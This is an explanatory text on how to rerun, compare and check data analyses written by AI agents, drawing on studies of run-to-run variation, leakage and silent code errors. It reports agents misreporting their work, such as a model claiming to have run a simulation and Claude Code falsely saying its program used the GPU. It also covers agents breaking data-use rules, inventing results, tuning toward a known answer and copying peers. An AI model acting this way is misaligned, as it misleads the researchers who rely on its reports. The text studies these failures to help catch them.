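A stricter design prevents the language model from supplying any numbers. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for engineers who need to know how likely a structure is to fail. In one example, a user describes a steel column and asks for the probability that the load will exceed what the column can bear.

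One agent turns the description into a list of variables and a formula for failure, and asks the user about anything missing. Another recommends a type of method, which the user can accept or change. A third writes a short script that calls a library of solvers the researchers had already validated. An ordinary program called the Runner then executes the script and reads the failure probability and a related safety index from its last two lines. A final agent explains the result in words. If the Runner can't read the two values, it returns an error, and the final agent has to report that the analysis failed. For the column, the Runner returned a failure probability of 0.39%, or about 1 in 258.

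Jeon and colleagues tested the system on 20 problems and compared its results with direct answers from Gemma 4, the open-weight model that most of the system's agents use.

| | System with the Runner | Direct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error in the failure probability | 3.8% | 76.6% |
| Problems with an error above 20% | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Problems with an error above 50% | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

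The direct answer to the column problem was nearly nine times too high. It included the words "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although the model had no way to run anything. Someone who read only that answer would reasonably have assumed that a simulation existed.

The comparison somewhat favours the Runner, because Gemma 4 is a fairly small model and the researchers switched off its written reasoning. A leading model working without code would probably do better than Gemma 4 did.

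The system also made a large mistake of its own on a bridge girder, giving a failure probability of 0.12% when the reference value was 2.3%. It had chosen a fast method that treats the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions as flat, but this girder's boundary was strongly curved. Gemma's direct answer was closer. Anyone could trace the 0.12% to the script and the solver, but Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that being traceable doesn't make a number accurate.

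The same design would suit the blood-pressure trial. The agent would write the script, and a fixed program would run it, read results.json and fill in the sentence. The agent could still choose a bad method, but it couldn't type −6.8 into the sentence itself. The design works best when people know in advance which numbers the report needs. A scientist exploring unfamiliar data doesn't know that yet, so a full history with a reviewer, as in Claude Science, is more practical.

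### What AI-scientist systems release

Developers of "AI scientists", agents that carry out stages of research and sometimes write whole papers, usually publish their code but less often publish the record of a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*.

| Released or disclosed | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
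| How the developers selected the results they report | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 (38%) |

An execution trace is a step-by-step record of what the agent did. Someone with the system's code can run the agent again, but it may take a different path. A reader who wants to check a reported result needs the program the agent wrote for it and the program's output. The reader also needs to know whether that result was the only one or the best of fifty, and a third of the systems don't disclose this.

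These percentages are approximate because the sample is small and one person did most of the labeling. A second person, working only from abstracts, agreed with 90% of the labels for released materials in a sample of ten systems. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs. If it resembles the notebooks and R files in the rerun studies, much of it doesn't run, so 83% is probably an upper limit on how many of these systems an outsider could easily run.

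### If nobody reads the code

All of this assumes that somebody will look at the record, but an agent can write a thousand lines in minutes, and few people will read them. The ecology papers in *Functional R code is rare* had about 1,600 lines of code each, which would take nearly four and a half hours to read at ten seconds a line. In the earlier example of a $1,000 error, it was worth paying a statistician for only a few minutes.

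Code that nobody has read is still useful, because anyone can rerun it, test it, or read it later if a result looks wrong. The neuroscientist writing in The Transmitter had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a version of a brain-imaging tool that was supposed to run faster on a Mac's graphics processor. Claude reported that it did, but quick testing showed that the program wasn't using the graphics processor at all and was much slower than the original. However, tests only find the faults they cover, and a wrong choice about blank readings can pass every test. The person who publishes the result remains responsible for it, so at least the code that determines the main numbers has to be short enough to read.

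Calling well-tested libraries shortens code more than anything else. The core of Jeon and colleagues' script for the steel column is five lines because the solver does the mathematics. The script for the 400 patients has about 30 lines, which would take five minutes to read at the same speed, and only a few of those lines do the calculation.

Agents also write code that an analysis doesn't need. The Matsen Group tells Claude not to keep code compatible with older versions, since a lab is usually the only user of its own scripts. Removing fallbacks also helps, because each one adds a path that a reviewer has to follow. Exploratory plots and abandoned attempts can go in a separate file.

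Long functions, the named blocks that make up a program, are harder to check than short ones. Trisovic and colleagues estimated that functions in the R files they studied averaged 82 lines, while experienced software engineers recommend about ten. A reviewer can check a ten-line function called `exclude_missing_readings` without keeping the rest of the program in mind.

Shorter code may also be more likely to run. In the ecology study, the estimated chance that a paper's code would run was 23% at about 1,600 lines and 13% at about 3,900. Longer programs often belong to more complicated projects, so cutting lines alone might not help.

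Some analyses can't be short. For these, the Matsen Group writes a second, very readable program for a small part of the data, checks it carefully and confirms that the full program gives the same results. For the trial, one extra line would save each patient's change to a file:

```python
used.assign(change=change).to_csv("changes.csv", index=False)
```

A clinician who doesn't read Python could then check ten of the subtractions against the original readings and average each group's changes in a spreadsheet.

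## What changes when an analysis is run again

The script for the 400 patients prints −6.3 every time someone runs it on the same file. An agent that gets the same question in a new session writes a new script, which might compare only the second readings and print −6.1. People call both of these running the analysis again, but they test different things.

### Three kinds of repetition

| What stays the same | What can still change | What agreement shows |
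| --- | --- | --- |
| The script and the data | Software versions, hardware, random draws without a seed | The saved files are enough to produce the number |
| The agent, the request and the data | The method and the code as well | The request leads this agent to the same answer |
| The question and the data | The analyst as well, whether a person or another model | The answer doesn't depend on one analyst's habits |

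None of these is a replication, because nobody collects new data. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because an agent that fills the blank readings with zeros once may do so in every session. Agreement with a different model or a person is stronger evidence, although models that learned from similar code can make the same mistake.

If the saved script gives a different number when it is run again, something is probably missing from the saved files. If two sessions with the same agent give different numbers, either the request left a choice open or one of the scripts contains a mistake, and comparing the scripts will usually show which.

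### Why a direct answer can change at temperature zero

A language model can produce different text for the same question even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

Computers store most numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, and they round after each step. The order in which a program adds numbers can therefore change the result. In Python, 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because adding 0.1 to a 21-digit number rounds the 0.1 away.

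A model's token probabilities come from a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it may split up the sums differently depending on the batch size. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. When the same question is asked again, the server can therefore add the same numbers in a different order, which shifts the probabilities slightly.

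Rerunning a model at temperature zero can change its output only when two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and more differences followed. If two digits are almost equally likely when a model is adding up blood pressures, the rest of its calculation can change in the same way.

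The company then rewrote the relevant software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running open-weight models. People who use a model through a company's website usually can't control any of this.

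On the code route, the same small shifts can change which program the model writes.

### 480 attempts at one analysis

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much results vary when a model writes a new program each time. Their data were 3,718 appointments to government organisations in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, in 12 yearly files with ordinary faults such as inconsistent names and blanks. The task had five steps:

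1. Combine the files.
2. Mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person had already held the same position in the same organisation.
3. Calculate the share of reappointments for each organisation in each year.
4. Fit a straight line, called a regression, to see how that share changes with the number of appointments.
5. Plot the points and the line.

The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3 at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They gave each model the five steps either in one prompt or in five separate prompts. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini doesn't let users set a temperature, so all 80 of its attempts ran at its default of 1.

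A single prompt tended to work better, because with separate prompts one failed script stopped all the later steps. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with a single prompt and none with separate prompts, where its second script always mishandled a file path.

Nearly all the programs that ran produced files with the right columns and plausible values. But the slope of the line varied in size and even in sign. Attempts with the same model, prompt and temperature could give different slopes, even at temperature zero. The slopes fell into distinct clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute mostly to how the programs prepared the data.

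Sorting affected which appointments counted as reappointments. Suppose someone joined a health board in 2013 and again in 2016. A program that sorts the records by year marks the 2016 record as the reappointment. A program that uses another order may mark the 2013 record instead, which changes the rates for both years. Programs also differed in how they ordered tied records.

About 1.5% of the records didn't name an organisation. A program could drop those records or keep them as a separate group, which added points to the regression. Programs also started with different records, because some left out whole files or read the years differently.

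The slopes cluster because each of these choices has only a few options. Three choices with two options each allow at most eight slopes, and every program written with the same choices produces the same slope.

The conclusion varied less than the slope. Most attempts reproduced a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship, although a few of the single-prompt attempts could have led someone to report a significant one. The human analysis is only one reasonable version, so a different slope isn't necessarily wrong.

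This test covered one task on one dataset. Each model wrote its program in a single attempt without seeing any output, so it could not detect that a file was missing. An agent can inspect its results and try again.

### Identical agents, different results

Results still vary between runs when agents can test and improve their work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1.

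The study had 584 runs. In its main part, each of six pairings of an agent program with an open-weight model ran 52 times with the same data, prompt and computing budget.

| Comparison | Typical difference in score |
| --- | --- |
| Rerunning a finished program from scratch | About 0.0002 |
| Running the same pairing again (standard deviation) | 0.0107 |
| The best pairing's average against the worst's | 0.0095 |

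Running the agent again changed the score about 50 times as much as rerunning its program. This variation also made comparisons based on few runs unreliable. In comparisons of two agents on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28–44% of possible draws.

These figures don't transfer directly to a question like the one about the trial, because improving a prediction is open-ended, while a well-specified average has one right answer. The prediction task also had a fair way to choose between runs, which was to score them on a separate set of flights. Keeping the best of three attempts this way raised the typical score by 0.0081. In the trial, a difference of −6.8 isn't a better answer than −6.3 just because it is larger, and choosing the run with the largest effect would be p-hacking.

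Even in the flight study, the highest score was unreliable. Ten of the 312 main runs broke the rules on data use, for example by training on the evaluation file, and the seven highest-scoring runs were among those ten.

Variation can begin when an agent chooses which explanations to test. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) used an agent to work out which physical effects explain measurements of light from tiny defects in crystals. Given identical instructions, the agent wrote 30 research plans for each of two experiments. The average overlap between the explanations that two plans proposed to test was 0.64 for one experiment and 0.84 for the other, where 1 means the explanations were identical.

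The researchers then fixed one plan per experiment and had the agent carry it out 35 times. Apart from some outliers, the results agreed closely. The middle half of the estimates spanned less than 1.8% of the median for every quantity in the first experiment, and less than 0.06% in the second. Most of the variation came from choosing the plan. A more detailed request should therefore make an agent's runs agree more, but that agreement is little evidence that the plan was good.

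### People disagree too

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Many-analyst studies like this one attribute much of the disagreement to reasonable decisions about how to prepare and model the data, as with the New Brunswick slopes.

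Bertran and colleagues had AI agents analyze the red-card data and two other datasets in a total of 4,946 runs. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The results of the remaining runs still differed, in one dataset even in the direction of the effect.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the request openly encouraged the agent to search for a supporting result than when it described the hypothesis as implausible. The red-card data are a weak test of independent analysis, though, because the findings are famous. In pilot runs, some agents recalled published results instead of analysing the data.

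A single choice can cause most of the disagreement between analyses. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large American stock fund. When estimating how fast trading volume had grown, some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and this choice accounted for 95% of the variation in their estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points of growth a year, but at most 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure.

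The agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams had used on similar questions, so agreement among agents may hide choices that experts would dispute. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of their results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread a lot, but mainly because the agents copied them. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the analysts have seen each other's work.

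A reader usually can't tell from one report whether another run would reach a different conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the agents' reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%.

### Recovering a published result

A second analyst often starts from a published paper and tries to get the same result. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this, using AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers. An AI evaluator with access to experts' instructions scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

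| What the agent had to work from | Success rates of the five agents |
| --- | --- |
| The paper, sometimes with templates or examples | Near zero for all but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
| The paper and the essential code, trained models or data | 37–71% |
| The paper and finished simulation results to interpret | 36–45% |

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best across all 85 claims, at 53%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 did worst, at 23%. Stronger models have come out since, so current rates are probably higher.

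The three rows contain different claims, and those without files may also have been harder. Still, the pattern matches the study of 600 social-science papers, in which human analysts exactly reproduced far more results when they had the authors' code. Huang and colleagues also tested a model that could read the paper and files but couldn't run anything. It identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims but often missed settings needed to reproduce it.

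One of the successes was doubtful. The claim was that a program predicting the structure of alloys had an accuracy of about 0.89 within a certain temperature range. The agent didn't know which column held the temperature and picked the wrong one. It then tried several ranges and kept the one whose result, 0.8894, was closest to the published figure. The evaluator scored this attempt 4 out of 5. An agent that knows the expected number can work towards it, so it is safer to withhold that number when asking for an independent check.

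Agents reproduce a study's conclusion more often than its effect size. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and a central claim from each of 180 studies and ran it five times per study. It produced a usable estimate for 169. The majority of runs reached the original conclusion in 80% of those studies, but the average effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%.

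For 82 studies, the researchers could compare the model with people who had reanalysed the same data. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of these studies, and the people did so in 83%. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the people could choose different methods from the paper's.

Removing the methods sections from the papers barely changed how often the model recovered the effect size. Either those sections lacked the details that mattered, or the model made little use of them.

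### Running every defensible version

Repeating an agent's analysis only tests the methods that the agent happens to choose. A multiverse analysis instead lists the defensible options for each choice and runs every combination. For the trial, an analyst could use either the change in blood pressure or the second readings alone. The analyst could also leave out the 22 patients with no second reading or make the cautious assumption that their blood pressure didn't change. With invented data, the four combinations might give these differences between the groups, in mmHg:

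| Measure | Leave out the 22 patients | Assume no change for them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in blood pressure | −6.3 | −5.8 |
| Second readings alone | −6.1 | −5.6 |

The drug beats its 5 mmHg target in all four versions, so that conclusion doesn't depend on either choice. Filling the blanks with zeros isn't defensible, so −10.3 doesn't belong in the table.

It is hard to decide which options are defensible, and an analyst who has seen the results may favour options that give convenient ones. To avoid this, Gao and Xiao divide the work among four agents. One lists the options for a published paper's analysis, another rejects invalid options before anyone has run them, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code.

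Applying this method to ten papers from a management journal cost tens of dollars per paper. The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance. In one paper, every valid version of the analysis kept the original direction, but only 30% were statistically significant. These percentages depend on an AI's judgement of which versions are valid, so a reader should check the rejected options too.

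Brain imaging particularly needs such analyses. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 70 teams analysed the same brain scans, no two used the same workflow. Their system, Brain Researcher, helps an agent choose tools, run many versions of an analysis and record the decisions. Before a run, the researcher can fix the question, the allowed options and the criteria for success on a "commitment card", which the system seals so that later changes are detectable. Afterwards, a "claim card" records the conclusion, the conditions under which it holds and the checks it passed or failed.

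In one case, the system ran 480 versions of an analysis comparing 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without. One hypothesis was that the groups differ more in the connections between large brain networks than in those within them. The 480 versions contained 24 distinct comparisons that tested this hypothesis, and 12 of them supported it.

Whether a comparison supported the hypothesis depended entirely on how the researchers measured a connection. Every comparison that used either of two ordinary kinds of correlation supported it, but none did using partial correlation, which removes the influence of other brain regions, or mutual information, which also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line. The system recorded the claim as "qualified". Reporting only "50% support" would have hidden this dependence on the measure, which was the most useful finding.

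The case also shows that hundreds of versions can share one mistake. At first, the agent counted every statistically significant result as support, even when the difference went in the opposite direction, so support looked almost universal. The system's automated review missed the error, and a person found it by inspecting the code and results.

### How to repeat an agent's analysis

For a result that matters, this procedure covers all three kinds of repetition:

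1. Rerun the saved script in a new session on the raw data. Resolve any difference before going further.
2. Write down the main analysis, the number of runs and the grounds for rejecting a run. Do this before seeing more results.
3. Give the same request to the same agent in ten new sessions. Keep the model version and settings fixed, and don't reveal the earlier answer.
4. Repeat this with a model from another provider, as Cui and Alexander recommend. For an important result, ask a colleague to do an independent analysis as well.
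5. Group the runs by the choices they made. Read at least one script from each group, and reject runs for invalid methods, never for unwelcome results.
6. Put the defensible choices into one script that runs every combination.
7. Report the main result, the full range, the number of runs and rejections, and the choices that changed the answer. Save every prompt and script.

The sessions need separate folders. In Gao and Xiao's early tests, agents that could reach other agents' results found and copied them.

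Ten runs is a compromise between catching rare choices and limiting the number of scripts to read. If an agent makes a certain choice in a share q of its sessions, the chance of seeing that choice at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing a choice the agent makes a fifth of the time, but only 65% for one it makes a tenth of the time. At the trial's rate of about 3 cents a run, twenty runs would cost about 60 cents, far less than the time spent reading the scripts is worth.

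Averaging the runs doesn't give a better estimate, because the average depends on how often the model happens to prefer each method. The spread between runs is also no substitute for the usual margin of error. The margin of error describes how much the result might change with different patients, and the spread describes how much it changes with different methods, so a report should give both. For the trial, the part about the spread might read:

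> The planned analysis gave a difference of −6.3 mmHg. We also gave the same request to two models, ten times each. Fourteen runs gave −6.3, three gave −6.1 because they compared only the second readings, and two gave −5.8 because they counted missing patients as unchanged. We rejected the remaining run because it filled blank readings with zeros. Every defensible combination of these choices gave a difference between −5.6 and −6.3 mmHg.

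## Finding errors in code that runs

Agents often make silent errors, mistakes that change the result without stopping the program or raising a warning. Rerunning the code rarely exposes them.

### Three silent errors in one script

Suppose the trial has a second file, doses.csv, which lists the dose each patient took. It has an extra row for each of 20 patients on the drug whose dose the clinics raised partway through. An agent that has to add the doses to the analysis might write this:

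```python
import pandas as pd

try:
    df = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")
except Exception:
    df = pd.DataFrame({
        "patient": range(1, 401),
        "group": ["drug", "placebo"] * 200,
        "before": 150,
        "after": [141, 147] * 200,
    })

doses = pd.read_csv("doses.csv")
df = df.merge(doses, on="patient", how="left")
df["after"] = df["after"].fillna(0)

df["change"] = df["after"] - df["before"]
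means = df.groupby("group")["change"].mean()
print(f"Difference: {means['drug'] - means['placebo']:.1f} mmHg")
```

On the trial's files it prints −9.9 mmHg, every time and without a warning.

The `merge` line joins the two files by patient number. A patient with two rows in doses.csv also has two rows in the result, so 400 patients become 420 rows and 20 patients are counted twice. If their blood pressure fell by 15 mmHg on average, more than the other patients' did, the drug looks more effective than it is. The next line turns the 22 blank readings into zeros.

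The `except` block is an exception handler, code that runs only when something has failed. If someone has moved trial.csv to another folder, the script generates fake data for 400 patients and prints −6.0, which is close enough to the right answer that few readers would question it.

| Error, on its own | Printed difference | Trace in the data | Check that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −6.3 | 378 patients in the average | |
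| 20 patients count twice | −6.8 | 398 rows in the average | Add `validate="one_to_one"` to the merge, which then stops on repeats |
| Blanks become zeros | −10.3 | 400 rows in the average, lowest second reading 0 | Print each column's range just before averaging |
| Invented patients | −6.0 | No blanks, and every first reading is 150 | Rename trial.csv and confirm that the script stops |

The first two errors partly cancel, because the repeated patients dilute the zeros. An analyst who fixes only the join will see the answer move from −9.9 to −10.3, further from the truth, and may wrongly decide that the join was fine.

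The five checks in the longer script from earlier would miss all three errors if the agent ran them only on the table as first loaded. The repeated rows and the zeros appear later, and the invented patients pass every check because there are 400 of them, with unique numbers, the right group names and plausible readings. So the agent has to run the checks again on the table it uses to compute the average. At least one check should test for something that invented data is unlikely to match, such as the 22 missing readings.

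### Leakage, an error that improves the score

In many analyses, a model learns to make predictions from one part of the data, the training set, and the analyst measures its accuracy on the rest, the test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines data leakage as developing a model with information that would be unavailable for the prediction it is meant to make. Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* identifies leakage as a pervasive cause, across many fields, of results that other researchers can't reproduce.

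Suppose the analyst wants to predict at the first visit whose blood pressure will fall by at least 10 mmHg.

| Leak | How it could happen in the trial | Prevention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information from the future | The model reads the nurse's note from the second visit | Allow only columns that exist at the first visit |
| The same patient on both sides | The two rows of a repeated patient land in different sets | Split by patient instead of by row |
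| Repeated use of the test set | The analyst tries 50 models and keeps the one with the best test score | Lock the test set until every choice is final |

Some leaks inflate a model's score much more than others. If the analyst randomly puts 80% of the 420 rows in the training set, about six of the 20 repeated patients will end up in both the training and test sets. A model that has memorized those six and gets 70% of the other test rows right would score about 72%, only two points higher than without the leak.

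A leak through target encoding can be much worse. This technique replaces a category, such as the patient's clinic, with the average outcome of everyone in it. If the analyst computes those averages before setting the test patients aside, each test patient's own outcome becomes part of the input. That outcome makes up a hundredth of the average at a clinic with 100 patients and all of it at a clinic with one. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same models on the same splits. It found that leaky encoding of a category with no real information inflated scores more when each value of the category had fewer records.

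Unlike an ordinary bug, which can push a result in either direction, a leak usually makes a model look better, so selecting for high scores also selects for leaks. Suppose one run in ten leaks, and every leaky run outscores every run without a leak. An analyst who runs the agent ten times and keeps the highest-scoring model will end up with a leaky one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In the flight-delay study, the seven highest-scoring runs had all broken the rules on data use.

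SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a news digest written by AI models, reports that an October 2026 study of 220 data science tasks found the same link between leakage and reported accuracy. Most of the agents' solutions in the study contained at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with a stronger model or more elaborate agent software. The digest gives no rates, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is.

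*LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build models of clinical risk, partly on hospital records from more than a million admissions. Pursuing a higher score reliably favoured models that used information from the future, even with a simple optimiser that contained no language model. The language-model agents often built such models too. The pressure to use future information therefore comes from the goal of maximising accuracy that an agent is given.

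The blog Marginally Interesting (2026) describes a coding agent that was delighted by an error rate of 5% and offered to save the work. In the blogger's experience, such results often came from training data leaking into the validation data. A surprisingly good score is a reason to look for a leak before doing anything else.

### One eye study, 27 runs

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues looked for silent errors in a clinical analysis whose result they already knew. They used a published study of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, whose data and original R script are public. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data and a description of the columns, but not the published study or its script.

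In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for research questions. In another, they gave it three outcomes to study and asked it to plan and run the analysis. In the last, they supplied a detailed plan for it to carry out. They ran each prompt three times in each of three modes (an ordinary chat, Claude Code, and the more autonomous Cowork), for 27 runs in total.

| Stage | Result |
| --- | --- |
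| Research questions | 18 questions, averaging 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
| Statistical plan | All nine plans chose the right framework |
| Selecting the eyes | Seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plan left out 184 of 5,978 eyes |
| Running the statistics | All eight completed runs with a supplied plan included a variable that the plan excluded |
| Writing up | 8 of 17 summaries were fully satisfactory, and two had errors that mattered clinically |

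The code dropped the 184 eyes because of a strict inequality, the kind of mistake a programmer makes by writing > instead of ≥. The mistake wasn't visible in the headline result because every completed run estimated that the typical eye took 2.03 or 2.04 years to reach good vision, with or without those eyes in the data.

The agent included the number of injections each eye had received in the formula, even though the supplied plan excluded that variable and explained why. The original analysis had found that eyes able to read five more letters at the start reached good vision at 1.43 times the rate. Four of the eight runs gave a ratio between 1.22 and 1.26. The other four were within 0.01 of the original, so a reviewer who compared only the results would have approved four scripts that broke the plan.

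One run split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. This bug raised the model's concordance, the share of pairs of eyes that it ranks in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867. Like a leak, the bug made the model look better, and Wu and colleagues concluded that nobody could have detected it from the model's output alone.

A good plan didn't guarantee good code. The two best plans led to the worst outputs, and the vaguest plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes. The agent didn't test the statistical model's assumptions in any of the 27 runs. When the researchers asked for these tests in follow-up runs, it ran them in 17 of 18. Adding that request to the original prompt takes little effort.

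The original analysis isn't a perfect standard, because its model violated one of those assumptions, so "error" here means a departure from the published method. With one dataset, one model and three runs per condition, the exact rates are weak evidence about other analyses. It is more informative that separate sessions made identical mistakes, because this limits what a second run can reveal.

### Nesta's tests of Claude

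Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, turned its own past projects into tests for coding agents. Its *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* reports that Claude did extremely well on well-defined tasks. Every run succeeded at combining a stack of messy administrative spreadsheets into one dataset, and in another task every run built a classifier that beat the human benchmark on a held-out test set.

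Nesta then used spreadsheets in which the reporting method had changed partway through the series.

| What the prompt said about the change | Runs that produced a comparable series |
| --- | --- |
| Deal with any changes in reporting and methodology as appropriate | 0% |
| A change happened in a particular year | About 20% |
| The exact change in definition | 100% |

The failed runs returned datasets that looked clean. The agent was able to do the work but didn't figure out for itself what needed doing. In the blood-pressure trial, a similar fault would occur if one clinic had started measuring patients lying down instead of sitting. The readings would still be plausible, and only someone who knew about the change could tell the agent to correct for it. On other open-ended problems of matching, cleaning and aggregating data, success rates were around 20–30%.

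When asked to estimate the effects of survey features, the agent reported individual-level effects in R and population-level effects in Python, apparently because the most popular libraries in each language favour different approaches. In a reanalysis of a policy's effect, modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the method's core assumptions didn't hold for those data, but the agent didn't reach that conclusion in any of its runs.

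In another test, the agent had to work out how much each of several models contributed to a combined prediction. Its description of its method sounded reasonable, but a person who read the code found that the code used a different method, which wasn't valid.

Nesta first ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and later with the newer Fable 5, and saw no change in the results. Nesta doesn't report how many runs each percentage is based on, so the 20% is a rough figure.

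A larger study suggests that the problem isn't specific to Claude. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 research runs, 100 by each of eight models. It found implementation discrepancies in 72% of the runs and circular validation, where a result helps to confirm itself, in 69%.

### Four ways to check a program

A reviewer can read the code, rerun it, have someone write a second version, or test it on data with a known answer. Each method would catch different errors in the faulty script.

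| Method | Repeated patients | Zeros for blanks | Invented patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the code | Only if the reader knows that doses.csv has repeats | Yes | Yes |
| Rerunning it | No | No | Only if the file loads in one place and fails in another |
| Writing a second version | Yes, unless it repeats the mistake | Yes, unless it repeats the mistake | Yes, if it loads the real file |
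| Testing on a known answer | Yes, if the test data include a repeat | Yes, if they include a blank | Yes, by removing the file |

Of the four checks, only reading the code shows directly whether the method makes sense, and Nesta found its invalid calculation this way. But reading is slow, and code can look correct when the fault is in the data. The `merge` line is correct as written, so a reviewer also needs to see the row counts.

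Rerunning shows only whether the saved files produce the reported number. The faulty script would pass, because it makes the same mistakes each time.

Someone who writes a second version independently may still make the same mistake. In the eye study, seven of the nine runs that planned their own analysis selected 5,794 eyes, and two selected the correct 5,978. Two of those nine runs picked at random would both have selected the wrong number 58% of the time, differed 39% of the time, and both have selected the correct number 3% of the time. A majority vote among the nine would also have chosen the wrong number.

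The two versions should be compared at every stage. The estimates of 2.03 and 2.04 years seemed to agree, but comparing the counts of 5,794 and 5,978 would have revealed the error at once. For the trial, a reviewer could compare the number of patients in each group, the number excluded and the average in each group before looking at the final difference.

A known-answer test needs only a few rows, as long as they include the awkward cases:

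| patient | group | before | after | rows in doses.csv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | drug | 150 | 140 | 1 |
| 2 | drug | 150 | 130 | 2 |
| 3 | placebo | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| 4 | placebo | 150 | | 1 |

Pressure fell by 10 and 20 in the two patients on the drug, an average of 15. It didn't change in the one placebo patient with both readings, so the right answer is −15. The faulty script prints 58.3. A repeated patient or a blank changes the result much more among four people than among 400, so these errors are easier to notice in a tiny test file.

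An analyst can also test the script on the real data after removing the pattern it should find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, propose altering a dataset in reasonable ways to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise. In the trial, the analyst could shuffle the "drug" and "placebo" labels among the patients and rerun the script many times. If patients' changes within each group have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, about 95% of the differences between the shuffled groups should lie within 2.5 mmHg of zero. If zeros had replaced the blanks, that range would widen to about 7 mmHg on either side of zero. A script that used its invented patients instead of the file would print −6.0 every time.

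### How much AI reviewers catch

Increasingly, a second model reviews the code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how well this works using CrossAudit, a system in which a model from a different company reads the code and decides whether to block it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and tests hidden from the reviewer determined which ones were faulty.

| Code and review | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
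| --- | --- | --- |
| Short general functions, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short general functions, 20 readings by three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Steps of scientific programs, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Steps of scientific programs, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The faulty general functions had already passed a set of visible tests, so their remaining bugs were harder to find. One reading caught only 10.7% of them. Further readings caught more, but also wrongly flagged more of the correct programs.

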